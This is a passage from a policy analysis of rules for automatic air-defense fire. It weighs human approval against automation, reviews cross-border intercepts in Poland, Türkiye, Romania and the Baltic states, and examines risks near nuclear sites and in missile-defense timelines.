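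A rule could partly remove that decision from the government by allowing automatic fire over land only when civilian air traffic has left the interceptors' range. An exception for falling warheads and other weapons that nobody could confuse with an airliner would keep cities defended in a surprise attack. No single government controls the airspace at sea, so a navy could only warn airlines away and track their flights closely.

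Closing civilian airspace doesn't protect friendly military aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning jets, and a British commander wanted every aircraft to test its friend-or-foe equipment with a ground station after takeoff. That check might well have revealed the Tornado's fault. With these measures, a battery would have to fire more slowly only at objects flying down a corridor, but an enemy who learned where the corridor was could send missiles along it.

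### Does supervision or approval make fewer mistakes?

Whether requiring human approval does more good than harm probably depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in 20,500 for a missile, about the rate at which Patriot shot down friendly flights in 2003. Suppose also that requiring approval catches half of those mistakes, but that operators' hesitation lets through 2 percent of the real missiles.

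| Situation | Friendly aircraft saved by approval | Extra missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 friendly flights, 9 missiles | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 friendly flights, 100 missiles | 0.0002 | 2 |

Under these assumptions, approval is clearly worthwhile in the first situation and harmful in the second. But the error rate during a raid is surely much higher than one in 20,500. The Gettysburg fired at one returning jet and nearly hit another within minutes. If the system mistook one friendly flight in ten, approval in the second situation would save half an aircraft on average but would still let two missiles through. Whether approval is worthwhile would then depend on how many people are aboard the aircraft and what the missiles would hit.

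A military could replace these assumptions with measurements by running the same simulated raids with trained crews in the operator-supervised and approve-first modes. The raids should include airliners off their usual routes, jets with broken friend-or-foe equipment and friendly aircraft returning through the attack. Crews should not know how many of these aircraft to expect. Researchers would count the wrong shots and the incoming missiles that crews engaged too late.

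Rare errors are difficult to measure. A system would have to classify about 60,000 friendly tracks without a mistake before researchers could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in 20,000. Software can process that many recorded tracks, but a crew can't. Researchers could instead give crews mostly difficult cases and adjust the results for how often such cases occur in real operations.

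Recordings of real near misses would help with that adjustment. The military could keep one whenever an operator vetoes a shot at a friendly aircraft, or the system labels a friendly aircraft hostile and later corrects the label. The Tornado would have been a near miss if the crew had waited a little longer before firing.

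## Intercepts near borders and over third countries

A defense can correctly identify and hit its target and still cause trouble with another government if the shot or its wreckage crosses a border. Since 2022 this risk has come up often along Ukraine's western border and on the route between Iran and Israel. Almost every case stayed minor. The exception came in November 2015, when a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border.

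| Who fired, and when | Target | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye, November 2015 | Russian bomber with two crew | Two Russians killed | Sanctions and seven months of rupture |
| Ukraine, November 2022 | Presumably a Russian missile | The interceptor killed two people in Poland | Emergency talks, no retaliation |
| Jordan, 2024 and 2025 | Iranian drones and missiles | Debris, a few injuries | Protests and an Iranian threat |
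| Poland and the Netherlands, September 2025 | Russian drones | A damaged house | NATO consultations and more patrols |
| NATO, defending Türkiye, March 2026 (four times) | Iranian ballistic missiles | Debris in several provinces | Türkiye asked Iran to explain |
| NATO, over the Baltic states, May to September 2026 (four times) | Drones, mostly stray Ukrainian ones | None known | An apology from Ukraine for the first |
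| Romania, July 2026 (three times) | Drones | None known | Investigations |

The 2015 shot was the only one in the table that had a crewed target and the only one that led to a lasting rupture. But the table doesn't include every such shot, and one crewed case isn't enough to tell how much the crew mattered.

### A crew aboard

Türkiye said it had warned the Su-24 ten times in five minutes and that the bomber spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Russia said the plane had never left Syrian airspace. Both crew members ejected. Fighters on the ground shot the pilot dead as he came down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt. Russia banned many Turkish foods, stopped charter flights that took its tourists to Turkey, and sent S-400 missiles to Syria. Relations began to recover only in June 2016, when President Erdoğan wrote to Putin to express regret.

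Clause 2 of the sample rule, on crewed aircraft, would not have prevented this, because a person decided to fire.

Poland faced a similar choice on September 23, 2026, when a Russian Mi-8 military helicopter flew about 300 meters across its northern border. The helicopter stayed for 42 seconds, more than twice as long as the Su-24, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Poland to ease rules for shooting down drones, missiles entering from Russia*. Poland tracked it and scrambled fighters but did not fire.

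Five days later, Poland announced that its pilots would no longer have to see a target before shooting it down. The pilot or the operational commander could authorize fire based on a radar reading. That should help against missiles, but it removes the check most likely to show that someone is aboard. Speed won't always distinguish a drone from a crewed aircraft, since a helicopter flies about as slowly as some propeller drones.

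The response to a shootdown may not be mild even if the aircraft has no crew. Drone shootdowns led to an Israeli strike on Syria in 2018 and nearly to an American strike on Iran in 2019, but those governments were already in a confrontation, unlike those of Estonia and Ukraine, for example.

### Where the wreckage lands

On November 15, 2022, during a Russian mass strike on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Until its origin was known, people feared that NATO would be drawn into a conflict with Russia under its collective-defense clause, according to tv3.lt's *Rusijos raketa Lenkijos teritorijoje*. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile. Zelensky at first denied this, but Polish investigators later confirmed it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Poland confirms Russian Kh-101 missile fell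 in Lublin region during mass attack*.

The Przewodów incident did not escalate because Poland and its allies waited until they knew more, and because the missile turned out to be Ukrainian. NATO's secretary general said that Russia was ultimately responsible because Ukraine was defending itself. It is much less clear what would have happened if the missile had been Russian.

Nineteen Russian drones entered Poland on the night of September 9, 2025. Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down, the first known use of force by NATO members against Russian weapons since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland*. Four airports closed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish foreign minister urges allies to consider intercepting Russian drones over Ukraine* (2025) reports that searchers later found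 wreckage in 17 settlements.

A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof that night, though nobody inside was hurt. Officials first blamed a drone. About a week later, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had malfunctioned and hit the house, and a government minister said this was probably right. Poles then argued over who had known and when. Poland blamed Russia for all the damage, asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and got more allied patrols under Operation Eastern Sentry. If the missile had hit a house in Belarus, the dispute could hardly have stayed within Poland.

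Polish commanders had already been wary of debris. In March 2024 a Russian missile spent 39 seconds over Poland, and they did not shoot it down because radar showed that it would leave. A spokesman said that the missile weighed over two tonnes and that debris from the weapon used to destroy it would have fallen on Poland too (*Ukrainska Pravda's Poland says Russian missile was not downed to avoid risk for locals (2024)*). In November 2026 Poland's prosecutor general, Waldemar Żurek, said that shooting down a missile headed for a forest or field was an unjustified risk, according to UA.News' *Poland explained why it isn't shooting down all Russian missiles*.

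On July 24, 2026, Romanian radars detected a drone off the Black Sea coast at 9:39 a.m., and a Romanian F-16 destroyed it at 11:02 (Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *Romanian F-16 downs drone after airspace breach, president says*). President Nicușor Dan said the shot was possible because the area below was uninhabited. An Italian jet had already fired at the drone and missed (Popescu (2026), in *F-16 downs drone in Romania's airspace for first time*). By July 26, Romania had shot down two more drones, the last of them over its territorial waters (Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romanian Air Force shoots down three drones in three consecutive days*).

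Holding fire also carries risks. A drone carrying explosives had crashed in the Romanian city of Galați that May and injured two people, according to The News International's *Romanian F-16 fighter jet shoots down drone over its airspace* (2026). In Latvia, stray drones led to the government's collapse. After one hit an empty oil refinery, the prime minister sacked her defense minister, then lost her majority and resigned.

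### Whose airspace, and whose weapon

Jordan lies under the route from Iran to Israel. When it shot down Iranian drones in April 2024, it said it was protecting its own people and airspace, and it gave much the same reason in June 2025. In 2024, Iranian media carried a threat that Jordan could be the next target, and Jordan summoned Iran's ambassador. Many Jordanians were angry that their air force seemed to be defending Israel. Still, Iran did not attack Jordan over the 2024 interceptions. Jordan's explanation was easier to accept because it fired at uncrewed weapons over its own territory.

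NATO's 2026 intercepts in defense of Türkiye were more complicated because the interceptors came from forces in the eastern Mediterranean. The first Iranian missile passed through Iraqi and Syrian airspace on March 4, and NATO destroyed it before it reached Türkiye, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. The Turkish defense ministry said the debris that fell in Türkiye's Hatay province came from the interceptor, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye says ballistic munition from Iran intercepted by NATO defenses* (2026).

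NATO hit the second missile on March 9, after it had entered Turkish airspace. Debris landed in empty fields and hurt nobody. European Pravda's *NATO shoots down Iranian ballistic missile in Turkish airspace* (2026) reports a ministry statement that stressed good relations with neighbors and promised to act against any threat. After a third missile on March 13, Türkiye was still asking Iran for clarification, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A fourth missile followed on March 30. The successful interceptions presumably made it easier for the Turkish government to be patient, since no citizens had been killed.

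Most of the drones NATO shot down over the Baltic states came from Ukraine, a friendly country. Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports that on May 19, 2026, a Romanian F-16 shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone, which fell in a swampy part of Estonia. Ukraine apologized about two hours later and blamed Russian jamming for sending the drone off course. The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) notes that NATO jets also shot down stray Ukrainian drones over Latvia in June and August. In September, Italian fighters destroyed a drone above a remote rural area of Lithuania after it came from Belarus and spent about half an hour in Lithuanian airspace. It probably carried explosives (Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district* (2026)), and investigators did not yet know whose it was.

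### What announcements did, and what leaders chose

Governments announced most of these shots within hours, some within minutes. This probably helped in Estonia, where the drone's owner wanted to apologize. But an announcement can't settle much when the other government rejects the evidence. Türkiye also announced the 2015 shootdown quickly and published a radar track, and Russia responded with a different one.

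Slow or mistaken findings also did less harm than one might expect. When three objects crashed in Poland during a Russian raid on November 20, 2026, officials first reported two missiles and a drone. Investigators later found that all three were Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to UNN's *In Poland, an investigation uncovered fragments of three Russian Kh-101 missiles* (2026). The error mattered little because nobody was about to retaliate during the investigation.

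That restraint was partly a political choice. Trump said Putin had not meant to send the weapons into Poland. Polish prime minister Donald Tusk disagreed, but said he understood the United States did not want to start another spiral of escalation, according to СЕГА's *В Полша са се взривили три руски ракети* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, thought the incursion was deliberate and warned that a mild response would teach Russia it could go further (NV's *Кремль стремится нормализовать атаки* (2026)).

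These cases are therefore poor evidence about automatic fire in a tenser crisis. As far as has been reported, people decided to fire in the Polish, Baltic and Romanian cases, and in Lithuania and Romania they had half an hour or more. Either the drones belonged to a friendly country, or both sides had reasons to call the incident an accident. At Przewodów, leaders needed most of a day to work out whose missile it was. If two rivals had their missiles ready and expected an attack, a stray interceptor that killed two people could look like the first shot. Leaders could still call it an accident, as long as the other side's systems had not already fired back.

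### Should Ukraine's neighbors fire into Ukraine?

Ukraine has long asked its neighbors to shoot down Russian weapons while they are still over Ukraine. Foreign minister Andrii Sybiha repeated the request the day after the 2025 drone incursion into Poland, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian foreign minister urges NATO to down missiles and drones over Ukraine* (2025). His Polish counterpart, Radosław Sikorski, called the idea "worth considering" but said Poland could not decide alone.

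Poland asked NATO to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine at a meeting of NATO ambassadors on November 23, 2026. Some countries supported the proposal, but it lacked the unanimity it needed, and some feared that it would make NATO a party to the war. These accounts come from unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *Poland asks NATO to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine*. On November 25, Sikorski argued that shooting down an approaching missile over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defense. Poland's deputy defense minister, Cezary Tomczyk, said that NATO did not support the idea because of the complications (The Kyiv Independent's *Poland plans no-fly zone near Ukraine border*). By December 2, the foreign ministers of Finland and Iceland were willing to discuss the proposal, though neither endorsed it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Finland, Iceland ready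 to discuss Polish proposal to intercept Russian missiles*.

Ukraine's consent answers the sovereignty objection. The proposal also covers only uncrewed targets, and a battery in Poland could fire at them without a pilot crossing the border. NATO's first intercept in defense of Türkiye is a partial precedent, because it hit a missile that had not yet reached allied territory.

But Sikorski's argument depends on knowing where a missile is going. The Polish spokesman said in 2024 that Russia makes missiles circle around to hit Ukrainian targets from the west, so a missile flying toward Poland may be on its way to a Ukrainian city. On November 20, 2026, Polish forces tracked 11 potentially threatening objects, and only three crossed the border. Firing at all 11 would have meant defending Ukraine as well as Poland. Ukraine would welcome such a policy, and supporters may think it's right, but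 they would have to justify it partly as help for Ukraine, because self-defense doesn't cover all of it.

NATO would also have to avoid hitting Ukrainian pilots. On July 30, 2026, Ukrainian jets without NATO-standard friend-or-foe equipment were chasing Russian missiles near the border, so Polish radar operators could not rule out mistaking a jet for a missile, according to Інше ТВ's *Польські військові досі пояснюють, чому не збили російську ракету* (2026). An interceptor or its debris could also kill Ukrainians on the ground.

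### What waiting at the border costs

Under clause 3 of the sample rule, an automatic defense has to wait until its target crosses the border before intercepting it. The time left to intercept then depends on how fast the target flies and how far inside the border its destination is.

| Distance from border to target | Drone at 180 km/h | Cruise missile at 900 km/h | Warhead at five times the speed of sound |
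|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 30 km | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 90 km | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 53 seconds |

The warhead times assume level flight, and a warhead that falls steeply takes longer to cover the same ground. Even so, clause 3 could leave an automatic defense almost no time to protect a city near a hostile border from ballistic missiles. Seoul, for example, is only about 50 kilometers from North Korea. A person could order the intercept before the missile crossed the border, perhaps for a whole salvo at once, but there may not be time for that either with short-range missiles.

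Poland's experience suggests that identifying a cruise missile is a bigger obstacle to intercepting it than the border is. The missile that crossed on July 30, 2026, flew for more than five minutes before it crashed about 90 kilometers inside the country. The Polish commander had authority to order fire, but the law required his pilot to identify the target first, and the missile fell before the pilot could do so. Many of the ground-based air defenses protected particular sites and could not reach it. In November, one missile came down roughly 50 kilometers inside Poland, or about three minutes' flight, by the defense minister's estimate in UNN's *Poland explained why the military did not shoot down Russian aerial targets* (2026). A Swedish pilot could not see his target in bad weather. Poland had relaxed its own identification rule in October, but jets under NATO command still had to identify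 targets visually, according to Deschide.md's *Polonia critică reacția NATO după incidentul cu rachetele rusești*.

An automatic battery within range could have fired in those minutes without violating clause 3, but it might also have fired at a Ukrainian pilot. In July, a Ukrainian pilot chased the missile almost to the border and turned back about 20 seconds before it crossed, because Polish F-16s might have engaged him. Stopping at the border kept the two countries' defenses from shooting at each other, but it also meant that the pilot closest to the missile left the chase to another pilot, who never managed to identify it.

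Poland's planned no-fly zone would make that handover easier. The zone would extend a little over ten kilometers from the border and let pilots fire without seeing the target. A cruise missile crosses ten kilometers in 40 seconds, so the zone would allow earlier shots only if the interceptor were already close. Ukrainian pilots chasing a target would also have to stay out of the zone or have a reliable way to identify themselves.

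Clause 3 could allow earlier launches if it applied to the place where the interceptor will hit the target. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach a cruise missile, the battery could launch when the missile is still five kilometers outside the border. But on July 30 another object came within about five kilometers of Poland and then turned east. A battery that had already fired would have had to destroy its interceptor in flight or let it follow the target into Ukraine. The clause should therefore allow early launches only with interceptors that destroy themselves before they cross the border.

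The clause also needs an exception for allies. NATO's interceptors were defending Türkiye with its agreement, so it would make no sense for the clause to stop them at its border. Drafters could treat the airspace of any country that has consented in advance as inside the line. A government might then pressure a weak neighbor into consenting, so consent should be public and easy to withdraw.

None of these changes would have prevented the two deaths at Przewodów. Ukraine was presumably firing at a missile over its own territory, which clause 3 allows, and the interceptor kept going into Poland. Poland's chief of staff, Wiesław Kukuła, said in 2024 that destroying a missile from one side of the border can have consequences on the other. A rule could require the system not to fire automatically when it predicts that wreckage, or an interceptor that misses, would land in a neighbor's town. Near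 a crowded border, this rule might block many shots, including some that would have protected the defender's own towns.

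## Nuclear sites and strategic missiles

Leaders had time to investigate the deaths at Przewodów partly because the accident did not threaten any country's nuclear forces. A government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear weapons, or the radars that warn of a nuclear attack, would feel much more pressure to act at once. Air defenses can add to that pressure if they fail to protect a site that nuclear forces depend on, or if their interceptors look like an attack. They must also defend against missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

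### How conventional fighting touches nuclear forces

Nuclear entanglement occurs when conventional and nuclear forces share sites, sensors, missiles or command links, so that fighting one also affects the other. The Carnegie Endowment also uses "entanglement" for the threat that conventional weapons pose to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missile launches, but they can also detect conventional ones and give regional missile defenses time to prepare. In a war, Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past defenses in Europe, and Americans would think Russia was preparing for nuclear war. James Acton, who co-directs Carnegie's nuclear policy program, gives this example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

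Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war:

- crisis instability, in which a country fears it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them
- "misinterpreted warning", in which it takes a conventional attack on its warning or command systems for the start of a nuclear one
- the "damage-limitation window", in which it hopes to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before launch and worries that it will soon lose the means to try

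Acton later added that he doesn't think the United States could disarm Russia or China. He argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option of trying, especially if they didn't understand how badly it would work.

Missile defense makes some of these risks worse. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, wrote that only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was then likely to help much in defending against conventional ballistic missiles. He expected more of these radars to be used this way as conventional missiles gained range, which would give an enemy a reason to attack them in a conventional war. He also warned that future hypersonic air-defense missiles could threaten the aircraft that carry nuclear commanders. Clause 2 of the sample rule would forbid automatic fire at such an aircraft because it has a crew, provided the system recognized it.

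*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, when a state does something it never meant to do, from inadvertent escalation, when it acts on purpose without knowing it has crossed the other side's red line. An automatic defense could cause the first by shooting down an aircraft it had misidentified, and the second by correctly hitting a surveillance drone that the other side relied on to protect its nuclear submarines. A cap on engagements wouldn't help in either case, just as it wouldn't have helped with most of the airliners.

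### The attacks on Russian radars and bombers

On May 22, 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked an early-warning site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and damaged at least one of its two radars. A few days later, Ukraine attacked a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-controlled territory, but did not visibly damage it. Both sites face south and watch for ballistic missiles, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* (2024) described the Armavir attack as apparently the first of its kind.

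Ukrainian officials said the radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. Acton calculated that Armavir could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and he thought it implausible that Orsk contributed anything meaningful. The US government believed the sites played no part in the war and told Ukraine it was concerned about the attacks. Ukraine may therefore have thought it was attacking conventional sensors, while the United States, its most important ally, saw them as nuclear sensors.

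Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response" and blamed Washington for not preventing the attacks. An article in Responsible Statecraft, *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*, argued that the world may briefly have come closer to a catastrophic nuclear accident. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, guessed that the United States had at some point hinted that Ukraine should be careful with certain targets, according to Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

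A year later, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear bombers with 117 small drones launched from trucks parked near four air bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. The drones located and struck some of their targets without a pilot, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that analysts at Jane's confirmed heavy damage to at least 22, while Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, says around 15 were struck.

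The attack met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine, but CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. That is only partly reassuring, because bombers carry only about a fifth of Russia's strategic warheads. Gough, an analyst at the Open Nuclear Network, warns that a strike on missile silos or submarines could bring a very different response, and that Ukraine might not see the difference after getting away with this one. He adds that exaggerated damage reports can create pressure to retaliate before anyone corrects them.

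Ukraine has kept attacking weapons that can carry nuclear warheads. In November 2026 its General Staff claimed to have damaged three MiG-31s at Savasleyka, a base for aircraft that carry the Kinzhal missile, according to Malawi24's *Five Russian warplanes hit in Ukraine strike* (2026). Nobody has independently verified the claim.

### Automatic guns around a bomber base

If Russia had put automatic guns around its bombers, they would have fired only over Russian territory and hit only small drones, which probably wouldn't have alarmed another nuclear power. Losing the bombers is more dangerous, because it may make Russian leaders worry about the rest of their nuclear forces. Automatic defense of sites like these probably reduces the risk of nuclear war.

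Clause 6 of the sample rule requires a person to approve any engagement near a listed nuclear site, which would have made those bombers harder to protect. If Ukraine had divided its drones evenly among the bases, each base would have faced about 29. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers five kilometers in three minutes. If each approval took 15 seconds, a base would have needed three operators to approve every shot in that time, all starting as soon as the trucks opened.

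An automatic defense at a nuclear site could also cause a false alarm. If a gun beside a country's early-warning radar fires at a flock of birds during a crisis with the United States, its president may be told that the radar is under attack. To prevent this, the crew could still let the gun fire without approval but check a second sensor before reporting an attack to the national command. The report should also include what kind of object the gun fired at. Leaders who knew that the radar had faced only a few small drones might be less likely to conclude that a nuclear war was beginning, since a few drones would be a poor way to start one.

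### Mass raids in Russia's nuclear doctrine

*Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, which President Putin approved in November 2024, lists the conditions that make nuclear use possible. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, one condition is reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that cross Russia's border, including aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. The Belfer Center at Harvard says this condition was new in 2024.

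Read literally, Russia's nuclear doctrine covers Ukraine's record drone raid of November 2026, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The doctrine only lists conditions under which Russia might use them, and leaves the decision to the president. The Polish Institute of International Affairs concluded in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* that Russia was trying to intimidate NATO states and that the danger of nuclear use in the current war had not increased. Events since then fit that view. But the doctrine doesn't define "massive", and Russian leaders might judge 1,300 drones from Ukraine very differently from 300 cruise missiles from NATO.

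The condition also gives defenders a reason to keep large numbers of interceptors from crossing the border. Ukraine's interceptor drones resemble small attack drones, and a Russian radar operator may not be able to tell them apart. A few that chased Shaheds over the border would hardly matter, but several hundred launched automatically from a NATO country during a crisis might. Clause 3, which bans automatic fire across borders, therefore has a nuclear justification as well as a diplomatic one.

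### Missiles that could carry either warhead

Russia can put nuclear warheads on some of the types of missile it fires at Ukraine, though none it has fired there is known to have carried one. In May 2024 it held nuclear exercises with units that operate Iskander and Kinzhal missiles, according to Overt Defense's *Nuclear Tensions Simmer Following Nuclear Drills & Ukraine Radar Attack* (2024).

A crew has no reliable way to check whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Radar measures a missile's position and speed and may give a rough idea of its size, but an Iskander can look much the same with a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Intelligence agencies might notice trucks moving warheads out of storage, which would be a reason for general alarm, but the crew still wouldn't know which of ten missiles to worry about. Even the type of missile can be unclear in early reports, as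 it was after the raid of November 26, 2026.

The battery should try to stop the missile whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. The uncertainty matters more to national leaders, who may have to decide whether to retaliate before the missile lands. If they expect the defense to stop it, they can wait. An interceptor would normally destroy a nuclear warhead without causing a nuclear explosion, because that requires the warhead's explosives to detonate in a precise pattern. The interception could still scatter radioactive material.

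But a successful intercept can also cause alarm. Until someone examines the wreckage, the defender may not know what it destroyed, and either government can lie about it. The attacker may have meant the missile as a warning, and might fire several next time to make sure one gets through.

Russia appears to have used its Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, in that way. It fired the missile at Ukraine in November 2024 and again in January 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *Putin sends warning to Ukraine and West* (2026), a Ukrainian official said the January missile probably carried dummy warheads when it hit a factory in Lviv, about 60 kilometers from Poland. Podvig thought the purpose was to signal resolve, not necessarily to cause destruction. Russia had fired three Oreshniks by September 2026, each with six warheads, according to Mukhina's *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with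 six warheads at Ukraine three times* (2026).

Governments sometimes get a warning before these launches. The Pentagon said Russia had notified it shortly before the first launch, through a nuclear risk reduction channel. Orlova (2026) reported in *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns* that Ukraine's air force had publicly warned of a possible launch in June 2026. Such warnings give a commander time to decide who may authorize an intercept and whom to call afterward.

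Ukraine is testing an interceptor that would hit Russia's Oreshnik missile in near space, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests Space-Interceptor Weapons to Stop Russia’s Oreshnik Missiles*. The military journalist David Axe thinks it will need a lot more work (*Ukraine Is Testing A New Missile That Could Intercept Russia’s Powerful Oreshnik*, 2026). If it succeeds, Russia could no longer assume that a dummy warhead would reach its target and send the intended signal.

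India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025. Each fired missiles and drones into the other's territory, and each said its air defenses had stopped many of them. India also struck Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The attacks escalated until a ceasefire on May 10. The interceptions may have kept losses low enough for both governments to stop, or confidence in their defenses may have made them more willing to attack in the first place. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and one short war is too little evidence to decide between them.

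### Interceptors that look like an attack

Nobody is likely to mistake a Patriot interceptor for a nuclear missile, because it is too small and can't fly far enough. The interceptors that defend the American homeland could more easily be mistaken for one, because they are large multi-stage rockets launched from silos. They are based in Alaska and California and designed to hit a few missiles from a country like North Korea. The shortest route from North Korea to New York crosses eastern Russia and the Arctic. An interceptor launched from Alaska to meet a missile on that route would climb roughly toward Russia, and if it missed, parts of it might land there.

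Russian officers would have several ways to recognize what it was. They know where the silos are, they would probably have detected the North Korean launch, and they could see that only a few rockets were coming. But they could still make a mistake. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Historians disagree about how dangerous the incident was, and relations between Russia and the United States were much better then.

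Working radars make this kind of mistake less likely because officers can use their data to check the first report. Armavir's radars face south and would not have detected a rocket from Alaska, but damage to a radar that faced the right way could leave Russian officers without that check.

### A shield for a first strike

A rival may also fear missile defense because it could block most of the rival's retaliation after a surprise attack. Suppose one country has 500 nuclear warheads that can reach its enemy, and the enemy has 100 interceptors that each have a 70 percent chance of hitting. If the country launches everything, the interceptors stop about 70 warheads and 430 get through, so the defense is nearly useless. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 450 warheads, only 50 are left to retaliate. The enemy can then fire two interceptors at each, and only four or five get through.

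These numbers exclude decoys and are based on an extraordinarily successful first strike, which Acton thinks the United States could not carry out against Russia or China. But military planners tend to prepare for the worst case. A country that fears being left with 50 warheads can build more, or plan to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

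The dispute intensified in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. Until then, the United States had intended its homeland interceptors for missiles from countries like North Korea and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. The new shield is supposed to defend against Russia and China too, partly with interceptors in space. In May 2025, the two countries jointly objected that it would be destabilizing. Supporters reply that even an imperfect shield could stop a small attack or an accidental launch, and that both rivals were expanding or modernizing their arsenals anyway. Russia's objection is older than Golden Dome. Its 2024 doctrine listed an enemy's missile defenses and space-based strike systems among the risks that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter.

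Requiring human approval before interceptors fire does little to reassure a rival that fears a first strike, because the rival is worried about how many warheads the interceptors could stop. Only limits on the interceptors' number, location or capability would help.

### Shooting near reactors

Defensive fire near a nuclear power plant can cause damage even when it hits the right target. On August 24, 2025, Russian air defenses shot down a Ukrainian drone near the Kursk plant, according to the plant's press service. Nuclear Engineering International's *Drone strike sparks fire at Kursk NPP* reports that the drone fell, exploded and set a transformer on fire, and that the plant cut the output of reactor unit 3 by half. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found normal radiation levels nearby but had no independent confirmation of what caused the fire, according to NucNet, so the evidence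 for the shootdown is Russia's account.

Letting drones through may be worse, because a hole in a reactor building is usually a much bigger problem than a transformer fire. The reactors at Kursk lack the extra protective shell that many others have, as IAEA head Rafael Grossi pointed out on a visit in 2024 (World Nuclear News' *IAEA's Grossi warns of risks at Kursk nuclear power plant*). At Chornobyl, a drone severely damaged the structure that covers the destroyed reactor in February 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 309* (2025).

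It is best to stop a drone well before it gets near the plant, and automatic fire makes that easier. A rule could let the system fire at uncrewed targets without approval outside a ring of, say, five kilometers, and require approval inside it. An ordinary Shahed flying at 180 kilometers an hour takes 100 seconds to fly from the ring to the plant, so one operator could approve six shots. A jet-powered drone at 500 kilometers an hour takes 36 seconds, which is enough time to approve two. If a drone is heading straight for a reactor and no operator has responded in time, the system should probably fire anyway.

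### Clause 6 against the clock

The other half of clause 6 requires a person to approve the engagement of a long-range ballistic missile "where time allows". The table shows how much time there might be, based on rough flight times for a missile on an efficient arc. The defender is assumed to need two minutes to track a regional missile and get an interceptor to it, 13 minutes to do so for an intercontinental missile in space, and three minutes if the interceptor is already in orbit.

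| Target | Time before it lands or its engines stop | Left for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired from 300 km away | About 4 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Missile fired from 1,000 km away | About 8 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Intercontinental missile, hit in space | About 30 minutes | About 17 minutes |
| Intercontinental missile, hit while its engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | 0 to 2 minutes |

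An officer who needs 15 seconds has plenty of time to deal with a single missile in the first three rows of the table. A salvo from 300 kilometers away is harder, but most people wouldn't call those missiles long-range, so clause 6 wouldn't apply. A battery could keep firing automatically at Iskanders under clause 1 once the missiles had crossed the border.

Human approval is most useful when the targets are intercontinental missiles in space. In 17 minutes, officers can confirm the launch with a second sensor, and someone can call Moscow to say that the rockets leaving Alaska are interceptors. Commanders could easily use the phrase "where time allows" to skip these steps, so the clause would be better with a specific threshold. For example, it could require approval whenever the system predicts that there will be more than three minutes to decide.

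Space-based interceptors would be the hardest weapons to reconcile with the rule. To hit a missile while its engines burn, they have to fire within a couple of minutes, usually while the missile is still over the country that launched it. Clause 3 forbids doing that automatically. A government that wanted such a weapon would therefore have to keep an officer ready at any hour to approve firing within seconds, or abandon the rule. Full automation is especially risky here because a rocket carrying a satellite can look like a missile during its first minute.

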